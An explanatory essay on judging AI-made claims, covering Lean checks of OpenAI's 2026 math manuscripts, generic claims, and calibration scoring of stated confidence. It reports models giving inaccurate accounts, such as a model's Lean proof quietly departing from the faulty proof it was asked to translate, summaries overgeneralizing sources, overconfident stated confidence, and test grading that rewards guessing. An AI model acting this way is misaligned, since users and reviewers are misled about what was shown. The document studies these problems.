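A proof can cover all the valid files at once. Proofs can contain mistakes, as Wiles's first version did, but computers can now check many proofs. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, is one of the main tools for this. An author writes a statement and its proof in Lean, and the checker accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules. The evaluator should also check that the author has added no extra axioms and has not used the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a missing step.

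For C, the formal statement might be that for every file f, if f is valid, then running version 3.2 on f does not end in a crash. Before Lean can check a proof of it, somebody has to define "valid", "running" and "crash" in Lean. If the definition of "valid" mistakenly leaves out files larger than a gigabyte, Lean could accept a correct proof even though a larger file, valid under the real format, crashes the program. The definition of "running" might also assume unlimited memory, which no user's computer has. Even after Lean accepts the proof, somebody still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the original sentence.

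On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of the model on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them.

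Many of the claims in the manuscripts are universal, and some results refute such claims. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples among the 372 results. Most of the others prove or disprove a universal statement by general argument, which usually takes much longer to check than a single counterexample.

Papers without a Lean proof have been announced but not yet checked, like Wiles's proof in the summer of 1993. OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI also corrected 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to turn out to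 be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, Infobae reports. He is mainly worried about the papers that Lean has not checked.

In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi notes that none of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof. This fits Sutherland's worry but is weak evidence for it. The three papers share one error, so they count as a single case, and more than half of the main results had no Lean proof anyway.

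### When the code and the paper differ

A Lean proof settles a paper's main claim only if the formal statement it proves matches that claim. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November the Xena Project, a blog about formal proof, reported on 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For around 38 of them, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. theHigherGeometer (2026), who quotes the post on a social network for mathematicians, believes that another of OpenAI's documents has the same problem.

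One of the 38 papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. The blog calls that an impressive achievement in itself and adds that OpenAI never claimed the code proved the main result. An evaluator should mark the corollary as settled and leave the conjecture open, which requires recording what the code proves and not just that the paper comes with Lean code.

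For some results, it is easy to compare the formal statement with the claim. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper has 199 pages, but Leech and colleagues report that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which they conclude leaves little room for a rigged statement. A mathematician can compare the nine lines with the claim in an afternoon and let Lean check the proof. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems divides the work similarly, with careful review of each new problem and automatic checks of the solutions.

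Even a formal statement that matches exactly doesn't show that the written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a school-level example. The claim is that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

GPT-6 Astra received a faulty proof that factorises the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to translate the faulty proof into Lean, the model wrote a correct proof with the right factors, and Lean accepted it. This settles that the claim is true, but the user's proof is still wrong.

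Bastounis and colleagues explain why this happens. The model revises its Lean proof until the checker accepts it, but the checker does not compare it with the original. If the original contains an error, the model can only get its proof accepted by departing from the original.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI announced the proof and released the code in September 2026. In one step, the paper bounds a quantity using four more derivatives of a function than the result has, while the Lean code uses five, which gives a weaker bound. In another, the paper and the code reach different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues argue that mathematicians should review the paper like any other because the code cannot show that it is correct,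 but they do not claim that it is wrong.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen himself thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. An evaluator can therefore treat the result and the paper's proof as separate claims. The Lean proof supports the claim that solutions of the equations can break down in this way, provided that the formal statement expresses that claim faithfully. The claim that the paper's proof is correct needs its own settlement condition, such as a report from referees who have read the paper.

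Bastounis and colleagues argue that no general method can faithfully translate mathematical prose into Lean. Resolving the ambiguities in such prose can be harder than deciding whether a program will halt, and the difficulty can reach any level of the arithmetical hierarchy. This result concerns methods that must handle every possible text, so it does not prevent a person from checking one short statement. But it is a reason against marking thousands of papers by having one model translate them and another judge whether the translations are faithful.

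One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prizes is partly for proving that a theory based on the Yang–Mills equations, which underlie much of particle physics, exists. In late October OpenAI announced a proof of existence, and a group of physicists later released its Lean code. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the result is a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes unless the proof also establishes further properties. This is one critic's reading, but anyone can test it by comparing the formal statement with the description. The dispute has a definite answer because the Institute had written down what would count, even though the proof is more than a thousand pages long.

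### Why one unreliable program does not refute E

One counterexample would refute C, but E could still be true after almost any number of them. E is a generic claim, which is a general statement that has no word such as "all" or "most" and can be true despite exceptions. For example, "dogs bark" is true even though some dogs never bark.

People accept the generic claim "ducks lay eggs", although only adult females do, and "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus", although very few do. They also tend to reject "books are paperbacks", even if most books are. These judgments are evidence against reading a generic claim as a claim about most cases, which would make E true if more than half of the programs meet the description.

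The normality account interprets a generic claim as a statement about all normal members of a kind. A three-legged dog doesn't refute "dogs have four legs", because it isn't a normal dog. This explains how a generic claim can be true despite exceptions, but it leaves room to argue about what counts as normal. The account also fits the mosquito example poorly, since a mosquito without the virus is normal.

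The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie explains the odd cases by how people generalize. Roughly, she holds that a few instances are enough if the property is of a kind people expect to be characteristic of a species, such as how it reproduces. A few are also enough if the property is striking or dangerous and the other members are disposed to have it too. Otherwise nearly all members must have the property. It also matters whether the exceptions merely lack the property or have a vivid alternative to it. Her account fits the duck and mosquito examples better than the other two do, but it makes the truth of a generic claim depend partly on what people find striking, which an evaluator can't determine from crash records.

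An invented example shows how much the readings can differ. Suppose that nine out of ten programs in the language crash once per 1,000 hours of use and the tenth crashes 100 times, while all ten programs in a second language crash twice. On the majority account, E is true, because nine of the programs are more reliable than every program in the second language. On the normality account, whether E is true depends on whether the tenth program is an anomaly or a normal product of the language. On Leslie's account, E probably requires nearly all the programs to be more reliable, and nine out of ten is a borderline case. If E is about averages, it is false, because the first language averages 10.9 crashes and the second averages 2. Someone defending E could choose among these readings after seeing the data.

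### Generic claims in model summaries

Language models often produce such claims when they summarize research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than those in the source. Such conclusions can arise when a summary omits details that limit a study's scope. Most of the models overgeneralized even when the instructions asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

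All of these models are now more than a year old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The design is still useful because an evaluator doesn't have to decide whether a generic claim is true. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the scope of each summary with that of its source, and both texts are available to read. If a summary's claim is broader than the source's, the source doesn't support it as worded, though the claim may still be true.

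E could easily have come from a summary of a narrower finding. A study might report that 40 programs in one language crashed less often than 40 in another, on one company's computers, during 2024. A summary that drops the numbers, the company and the year, and uses the present tense, would read "Programs written in this language are more reliable". If the model gave a source, the evaluator should open it and restore what the summary left out before inventing new definitions. This also reduces the substitution problem, because the restored claim is the one the model had evidence for.

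### Giving E something to be wrong about

If there is no source, the evaluator has to supply a population, a comparison and a measure. One version might be:

*Take the 500 most downloaded programs in each of two named languages on FileHub on 1 January 2027. In a random pair with one program from each list, the program in the first language is more likely than the other to have had fewer crashes per 1,000 hours of use during 2027, according to FileHub's crash reports.*

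An unreliable program now counts against the claim in every pair it loses, and nobody can dismiss it as abnormal. With complete records, the evaluator can settle the claim by comparing all 250,000 pairs.

If collecting the records is expensive, the evaluator can draw 20 pairs at random, replacing any ties. If neither language had an advantage, the first would win 15 or more pairs only 2.1% of the time, so 15 wins would be good evidence for the claim. Fourteen wins would be weaker evidence, because 14 or more would occur by chance 5.8% of the time. The evaluator should choose the number of pairs and the pass mark before drawing any pairs, for the same reason as with D.

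The choice of measure can still decide the result. In the invented figures above, the first language does better in nine pairs out of ten, so this version of E is true, even though that language's programs crash more than five times as often on average. A user choosing one program might care about the pairs, but a company that has to run all ten would care about the average, so the evaluator should write a different version for the company before looking at any crash reports.

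## Measuring confidence on claims that get settled

Claim G, "I am 90% sure of that", needs a different test from claims A to F, because a single outcome can refute a stated confidence only if it is 100% or 0%.

In *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, Mahtani explains the difficulty with a pack of cards. Someone whose confidence is 1/4 that each of the 52 cards is a diamond is calibrated, because exactly a quarter of them are. Someone who has that confidence about one card and considers no others can't be calibrated, because the share of true claims in a set of one is either 0 or 1. Bas van Fraassen, whose argument Mahtani discusses, gets around this by asking whether adding similar claims would make the share match the confidence. It is obvious which claims are similar in the card example, but the evaluator has to choose them for G.

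### Two readings of "90% sure"

G may be a report about the model or a forecast about the world. If it is a report, it implies that the model would give the same answer on most other runs, and an evaluator can measure its faithfulness by asking the same question again. If it is a forecast, it implies that about nine in ten of the claims the model makes with this confidence are true, and an evaluator can measure the model's calibration by settling many of those claims.

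Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, made the first test exact. They drew 20 more answers to each question and counted how many contradicted the original assertion. The model's internal confidence in an assertion A is

conf(A) = 1 − (contradicting answers / 20)

They compared conf(A) with the assertion's decisiveness, dec(A), which is the probability a reader would assign to the assertion from its wording alone. The faithfulness of an answer is 1 minus the average gap between dec(A) and conf(A).

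Suppose the model asserts B, adds that it is 90% sure, and asserts C instead in ten of 20 reruns. Its internal confidence in B is 0.5, which is 0.4 below its stated confidence, so its faithfulness is 0.6. The evaluator can calculate this without knowing whether any file crashes the program. However, the measure counts only contradictions. "May 2024" doesn't contradict "14 May 2024", so a model whose reruns are vaguer gets the same internal confidence as one that repeats the exact day.

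A model can pass either test and fail the other, as two invented models show. Each answers ten questions about release dates.

| | Stated confidence | Reruns that agree | True answers | Faithful? | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 90% | 5 of 10 | Yes | No |
| Model 2 | 60% | 100% | 6 of 10 | No | Yes |

Model 1 may have learned its dates from a website full of mistakes, so it gives the same dates every time and accurately reports how consistent its answers are. Model 2 also never changes its answer, but it has learned that answers like these are right about 60% of the time.

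Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that faithfulness is the more achievable goal because it depends only on the model's internal state. They call errors like Model 1's "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can remove. This is reasonable advice for developers, but a user deciding whether to rely on a date needs the model to be calibrated. *MetaFaith* (2025) measures both how well a model's wording matches the agreement among its answers and how well that agreement matches accuracy, which helps an evaluator tell which match is poor.

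### Turning hedges into numbers

Models more often write "probably" than "90%", so the evaluator has to convert the word into a number. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses three small language models as stand-ins for readers. Each model scores an answer three times for how confident it sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then fit the nine scores with a Beta distribution, a curve over that scale with two parameters, α and β. Its mean, α/(α + β), is the confidence a typical reader would perceive. Its concentration, α + β, measures how closely readers agree.

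If the nine scores average 0.7 with a variance of 0.01, the fit gives α = 14 and β = 6, a concentration of 20. If the average is the same but the variance is 0.07, the concentration is only 2. An evaluator who recorded just "0.7" would lose this difference.

Yeh and colleagues measure calibration and faithfulness, but they use "faithfulness" to mean how little the truth would surprise readers. To calculate the surprise, they add 1 to α if the claim is true or to β if it is false, measure how far this moves the curve, and multiply by the concentration. In the example with close agreement, the surprise is 0.2 if the claim is true and 1.1 if it is false. With wide disagreement, the surprise is 0.8 if the claim is false. Unlike the test with reruns, this measure needs settled claims.

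Language models seem to read hedges much as people do. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), one model's scores for short answers correlated with human ratings at 0.884. But the confidence a reader infers from "probably" may differ from the model's confidence when it uses the word. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) therefore ignored human readings and calculated the average internal confidence behind each hedge for 13 models on 11 sets of questions.

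They then used these averages to predict the model's internal confidence in new sentences. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by 0.11 on average within the same set of questions and by 0.26 on a different set. The two errors were closer together for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.08 and 0.12. An evaluator who has worked out what confidence level a model's "probably" corresponds to in history questions should therefore check again before using that number for medicine.

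### Scoring 50 claims

Once each claim has a number and a result, the evaluator can calculate two common scores. Let cᵢ be the stated confidence in claim i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The Brier score is the average squared difference:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − cᵢ)²

Expected calibration error, or ECE, first sorts the N claims into groups with similar stated confidence. If group b has n_b claims, an average confidence of conf(b) and a share acc(b) of true claims, then

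ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Lower is better for both. Suppose a model states 50 claims at 90%, and 41 are true. Each true claim adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and each false one adds (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81, so the Brier score is

(41 × 0.01 + 9 × 0.81) / 50 = 0.154

A calibrated speaker would expect 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. With only one group, the ECE is |0.82 − 0.90| = 0.08.

A calibrated speaker would do at least this badly about 6% of the time, so the apparent overconfidence could be chance. The same share of true claims in a larger sample would be much stronger evidence of overconfidence. A calibrated speaker would get 82 or fewer right out of 100 about 1% of the time, and 164 or fewer out of 200 about 0.04% of the time.

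Small samples can also hide overconfidence. Suppose an evaluator calls a model overconfident only if at least ten of its 50 claims at 90% confidence are false, which would happen to a calibrated speaker 2.5% of the time. If a model states 90% confidence but is right only 80% of the time, this test would miss its overconfidence 44% of the time. ECE counts gaps in either direction, so chance alone would give even a perfectly calibrated speaker an average ECE of about 0.03 on 50 claims at 90%. If each of ten groups has a 6% chance of looking as bad as the example, the chance that at least one will is nearly even. Evaluators should therefore report how many claims each group contains.

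ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) adds the calibration bias, which is accuracy minus average confidence. In the example it is −0.08, which indicates overconfidence. But overconfidence on some claims can cancel underconfidence on others. If the model also states 50 claims at 60% and 33 are true, its bias over all 100 is only −0.01, while its ECE is 0.07.

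The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster expects the best score by stating what it actually believes. If its real credence is p and it states c, the score it expects is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on c, and the first is smallest when c = p, so exaggerating confidence can only worsen the expected score. For the 50 claims, using the observed share of 0.82 in place of p gives 0.0064 for the first term and 0.1476 for the second. Stating 82% instead of 90% would have improved the score only from 0.154 to 0.148, so most of the score reflects how often the claims were wrong.

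### Which claims belong together

If a model states 100 claims at 90% confidence and 90 are true, its confidence matches its accuracy overall, but it can still be miscalibrated on particular kinds of claims. If all 50 claims about release dates are true and only 40 of the 50 about crashes are, the model is underconfident about dates and overconfident about crashes. The forum post *What is calibration?* argues that this problem is unavoidable because there is no natural way to say which claims a calibration test should cover.

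A simplified version of its example uses a dial that stops at a random point between 0 and 1. A forecaster who knows only that the dial is fair should give about 90% to each of "It stops below 0.899", "below 0.900" and "below 0.901". These claims will almost certainly be all true or all false, so the forecaster will look badly calibrated on them. The same forecaster should also give 90% to each of "The first decimal digit is not 7", "the second is not 7" and so on. About nine in ten of these will be true, so the forecaster will look well calibrated.

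Correlated claims cause the same problem in ordinary tests. The 6% figure for the 50 claims is correct only if the claims are independent. If they came in ten groups of five, with each group either all true or all false, a calibrated speaker would have at least nine false claims 26% of the time.

One remedy in the post is to ask about the common cause separately. A forecaster might put the chance of an economic downturn at 4%, the chance of a company failing in a downturn at 70%, and the chance of it failing otherwise at 2.3%. Together these imply about a 5% chance that the company fails, and the evaluator can score the parts. If the forecaster gave only the total for each company, the evaluator can keep one company from each group that shares a cause and drop the rest. The evaluator should choose the groups before seeing any results, because otherwise someone could pick a grouping that makes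 the model look good.

The Brier score avoids part of the problem because it scores each claim separately. A model that assigns 90% to both dates and crashes scores 0.09, and one that assigns 100% to dates and 80% to crashes scores 0.08. But the average still depends on which claims the evaluator includes, and a test full of easy dates gives a misleadingly good score to any model that gets them right.

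### The same number for everything

Yona and colleagues (2026) describe a model that assigns 60% to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. A developer could produce this result by measuring a model's accuracy once and attaching that figure to every answer.

Such forecasts lack sharpness, the degree to which stated probabilities lie close to 0 or 1. Sharpness has no value on its own, since a forecaster can always be certain and still often be wrong, but it distinguishes between forecasters who are equally well calibrated. Suppose a second model states 90% for half its answers and 30% for the rest, and is calibrated at both levels, so its overall accuracy is also 60%. Its Brier score is 0.15, compared with 0.24 for the constant forecast.

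Another check is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The constant forecast scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and the second model scores 0.81. Yona and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found that most values for realistic factual questions were between 0.70 and 0.85.

That is lower than it sounds. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that was wrong on 25% of questions. To cut its errors to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, it would also have to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28% of them. They recommend plotting this trade-off in full, because a single figure for calibration doesn't show it.

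### A forecaster who knows nothing

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can pass a long-run calibration test without knowing anything about the subject. Imagine someone who states a probability of rain each morning and sees the weather each evening. An opponent who knows the forecaster's method controls the weather. If the method has no random element, the opponent can make it dry whenever the forecast is 50% or more and wet otherwise, so the forecasts never match the results. But if the forecaster chooses partly at random, and the opponent has to fix the weather before seeing the choice, the forecaster can always become calibrated. A simple method of this kind works as follows:

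1. The forecaster uses only the figures 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and records how often it has rained after each.
2. If the record for some figure is exactly right, or the forecaster hasn't used that figure yet, the forecaster states it.
3. Otherwise, there must be two neighbouring figures, say 40% and 50%, such that it has rained too often after the lower one and too seldom after the higher one. This is because it can't rain too seldom after "0%" or too often after "100%".
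4. The forecaster picks one of the two at random, favouring the one whose record has the smaller error.

Rain improves the record of the higher figure and worsens that of the lower one, and a dry day does the reverse. If the forecaster chooses between the two at random with the right odds, the expected gain and loss nearly cancel whatever the weather. The forecaster consults only its own record to do this. In the long run, for each figure it uses often, the share of rainy days comes within about ten percentage points of that figure, and the gap narrows if the figures are closer together.

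There are two replies. First, the method requires the forecaster to learn each result before making the next forecast. A language model that answers 1,000 questions without seeing any results can't use it, though a developer who adjusts the model after every test could do something similar. Second, a proper scoring rule reveals the lack of knowledge. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who says 50% every morning is calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25, while one who has noticed the pattern gets a perfect 0. Comparing a model's Brier score with that of a simple baseline, such as the constant forecast, shows whether the model's confidence contains any information.

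### What grading rewards

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so they don't score confidence. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a model guessing someone's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses when it is unsure gets a higher score than one that answers "I don't know".

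Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that under such grading, declining to answer is never the best choice, however uncertain the model is. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded this way and the tenth gave partial credit for saying "I don't know". They argue that models keep guessing when uncertain because developers train them to do well on tests like these, and that adding a few tests for honesty won't outweigh the rest.

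Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the score it can expect from answering is

p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

This is above zero only if p is above 0.9.

| Chance of being right | Expected score, ordinary grading | Expected score, threshold 0.9 |
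|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | −1 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −4 |

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale, with 1 − t points for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. Liu and Wang's training reward is this rule with the threshold t set to 0.6.

An evaluator who uses a single threshold learns only whether the model's confidence is above or below it. Suppose the evaluator instead averages the rescaled score over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and the model answers whenever its confidence c exceeds the threshold. A right answer then earns c − c²/2 and a wrong one earns −c²/2. Both equal (y − (y − c)²)/2, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and (y − c)² is the squared error used in the Brier score. For a given set of answers, the averaged score therefore rewards the same statements of confidence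 as the Brier score.

A stated penalty gives the model a reason to be careful, but no information about how likely it is to be right. Models also respond to penalties inconsistently. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) summarises several tests. In one, leading models declined to answer more often as the penalty grew, but not in a way that maximised their score. In another, the rate of declining hardly changed with the penalty, and results improved when the researchers applied a threshold to the models' stated confidence afterwards. Adding an "Unknown" option or an instruction to abstain sometimes had more effect than the size of the penalty. An evaluator who wants to measure confidence should therefore ask the model for a number and apply the thresholds separately.

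### How well models do

Calibration figures more recent than those of Wei and colleagues also show large errors. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (March 2026) reports an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27 for the confidence that four models stated in words, at least twice the 0.08 in the example of 50 claims. Confidence that the researchers corrected using known results had an ECE of only 0.03 to 0.11. This suggests that a model can contain better information about its own accuracy than its stated confidence reflects. The paper doesn't cover models released since.

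Models may be better calibrated before their final stage of training than after it. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before that stage and clearly worse afterwards.

Small models, which people run on their own computers, show the problem most clearly. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested 11 of them on school science questions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. In all 22 combinations of model and test, the median stated confidence was between 80% and 100%, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. The larger models had lower calibration errors only because they were more accurate, as stated confidence hardly changed with model size.

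Developers can correct a model's stated confidence afterwards, but Shen proves that such corrections have limits. Temperature scaling, a common method, converts each confidence c to log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)), and divides by a positive constant. Any confidence above 50% has positive log-odds, so it stays above 50% after the division. One model was right on only 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions. If all its confidences are above 50%, its ECE must stay above 0.276, the difference between 50% and 22.4%, whatever the constant. The best result was 0.283. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the log-odds, which can move confidences below 50%, and it reduced the ECE to 0.06.

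But neither method changes the order of the answers from most to least confident. If a model assigns the same confidence to its wrong answers as to its right ones, the correction won't separate them. The AUROC values in Shen's study lay between 0.47 and 0.66, so for most of the models, confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Deferring to a person, with a guarantee

A model with imperfect confidence may still be useful if it answers only when its confidence is above some threshold and passes other questions to a person. Shen sets the threshold using 200 questions with known answers. For each candidate threshold, Shen counts the errors among the answers above it and calculates an upper bound on the true error rate, extending the reasoning behind the rule of three to samples that contain errors. The bound is stricter than it would be for a single threshold because testing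 many raises the chance that one passes by luck. If the bound for a threshold is within the permitted error rate, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate above that threshold is too.

With a permitted error rate of 20%, only three of the 22 combinations qualified.

| Model and test | Questions the model answers itself | Errors among those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, science | 99.8% | 8.1% |
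| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

At 10%, none qualified, even though the first model's error rate on new questions was 8.1%. The sample was too small to guarantee a rate of at most 10%. With 16 errors in 200 answers (8%), the upper bound on the error rate is about 12%, even before the allowance for trying many thresholds.

The guarantee also assumes that future questions come from the same source as the 200. When Shen applied thresholds based on the science questions to TruthfulQA, all five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. An evaluator who had certified a model on release dates would need 200 new questions to certify it on crash reports, and could not collect any settled examples for claims that are never settled.

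## What a probability means when a claim may never be settled

Suppose a model assigns 60% to F, read as the claim that on some day a program with a higher score will have more users. An evaluator can never count F as a miss, so a model that assigned 40% might never get a different result. It is therefore unclear what either number means. One long-standing answer is that the number is a price for a bet.

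### Probability as a price

On the betting reading, someone whose credence in F is 0.6 thinks 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if F is true and nothing otherwise, and would buy or sell at that price. Bruno de Finetti, a statistician who helped found the subjective theory of probability, made this idea exact with a game. *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event* (Flaminio, Godo and Hosni, 2014) describes the game in detail. A bookmaker posts a price for each claim. A gambler then decides how many tickets to trade and whether to buy or sell them, and the bookmaker may not refuse. Since the gambler can take either side, the bookmaker has no reason to post a price that is too high or too low.

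If the bookmaker prices both F and not-F at 60 cents, the gambler sells the bookmaker both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one pays $1, so the bookmaker loses 20 cents whatever happens. If the prices are 30 and 20 cents, the gambler buys both tickets for 50 cents and collects $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. De Finetti proved in 1931 that a bookmaker avoids Dutch books exactly when the posted prices obey the laws of probability, which require the prices of F and not-F to add up to $1.

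The argument assumes that one of the two tickets will pay. With F, it is possible that neither ever does.

### Why de Finetti excluded such claims

De Finetti gave probabilities only to events that people could check. The bettors had to agree beforehand on what would verify or disprove an event, which amounts to writing a settlement condition. He called these events "verifiable", but "decidable" is closer to what he needed, because a bet has to be settled whether or not the event happens. He admitted that the notion was often vague, and he accepted some highly theoretical or idealized ways of checking.

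In *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, Berkovitz argues that most commentators overlook this condition and that it follows from de Finetti's view of probabilities as instruments for managing uncertainty. Their coherence mattered to de Finetti because incoherence could cost money. A bet on a claim that nobody can check is never settled, so someone could give 90% to the claim and 90% to its negation without losing any money. De Finetti's test therefore can't separate coherent numbers from incoherent ones here, and he did not count either as probabilities.

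Replacing bets with scores doesn't help. De Finetti later preferred a version of the Brier score, partly because people who bet against each other have reasons to hide what they think. Berkovitz writes the penalty as

penalty = Σ Hᵢ × ((Eᵢ − dᵢ)/kᵢ)²

where Eᵢ is 1 if event i happens and 0 if it doesn't, dᵢ is the stated degree of belief, and kᵢ is a constant that sets the size of the penalty. Hᵢ is 1 if people can check the event and 0 if they can't. When Hᵢ is 0, every answer from 0 to 100% carries the same penalty, namely none.

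The restriction also weakens the laws of probability. In quantum mechanics, an experimenter can measure an electron's position or its momentum, but not both at once. On de Finetti's view, each measurement result has a probability, but the claim that position and momentum both have particular values does not, so the usual rule for combining the two probabilities no longer applies.

Flaminio and colleagues turn the condition into a formal theory. They represent what people know as a state of information, and specify which later states people can reach from it. A claim is a fact if people already know whether it is true. It is an event if people don't yet know, but can reach a state in which they do, whether it turns out true or false. It is inaccessible if they can't reach any state in which they would know.

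Their example of an inaccessible claim states exactly how many raindrops fell on Russell Square in London last winter. A bookmaker might price tickets on this claim and on rain there tomorrow at 50 cents each. The ordinary laws of probability permit both prices. But a gambler can sell the bookmaker the raindrop ticket for 50 cents and never have to pay out, because the claim will never be settled. Only a price of zero prevents this, and the same reasoning gives the negation a price of zero. The zero price therefore doesn't express disbelief, because nobody can sensibly disbelieve both a claim and its negation.

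The three categories leave out claims that only one kind of result can settle. For example, the theory gives no probability to the claim that a program will halt. B has the same form as long as nobody can prove C, and so does F on the one-day reading. On this view, if a model gives 60% to F, that number is not a probability. This is a serious drawback in an otherwise tidy theory, since scientists and engineers often need to say how likely they think such claims are.

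### Prices that add up to less than $1

We can keep the bets and drop only the assumption that one of the tickets must pay. Gilbert Harman pointed out in 1983 that a bet on p wins when people discover that p is true, which may be long after p became true or may never happen. Weatherson builds a theory of probability on this in *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability* (2003). He imagines bets on whether the defendant in a famous murder case was guilty. The winnings earn interest from the day of the bet, so waiting costs nothing. It may still be reasonable to offer less than 50 cents for each of "guilty" and "not guilty", because the truth may never come out.

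At prices of 30 and 20 cents, a gambler who buys both tickets pays 50 cents and receives $1 if the question is settled, but nothing if it isn't. The bookmaker may gain or lose, so this isn't a Dutch book. If each price is 60 cents, the gambler sells both tickets to the bookmaker for $1.20. The bookmaker gets back at most $1, so it loses at least 20 cents. The two prices may therefore add up to less than $1, but not more.

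Weatherson gives four axioms, which leave open what logic to use:

- Pr(A) = 0 if A is a contradiction.
- Pr(A) = 1 if A is a logical truth.
- If A entails B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B).
- Pr(A) + Pr(B) = Pr(A or B) + Pr(A and B).

Classical and intuitionistic probability share these axioms and differ over which statements are logical truths. "p and not-p" is a contradiction in both logics, so the first and last axioms give

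Pr(p) + Pr(not-p) = Pr(p or not-p)

In classical logic "p or not-p" is a logical truth, so the probabilities of p and not-p add up to 1. Intuitionistic logic, which also blocks the last step of Fitch's argument, doesn't treat "p or not-p" as a logical truth, so the sum can be anything from 0 to 1. In Weatherson's betting game, a ticket on "p or not-p" pays only if people learn that p is true or that it is false, so its fair price, as a fraction of the payout, is the probability that they will find out.

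Weatherson also proves a counterpart to de Finetti's theorem. Prices break his axioms exactly when they are lower for one set of bets than for another that could never pay more. Like Weatherson, other critics of classical probability wanted to allow low degrees of belief in both p and not-p, but they gave up the rule for adding the probabilities of incompatible claims. Weatherson can keep that rule because he denies that "p or not-p" always has probability 1. Harman did not propose a new theory of probability. He thought that defining "and", "or" and "not" by probabilities would lead to intuitionistic logic, and took this as a reason not to do it.

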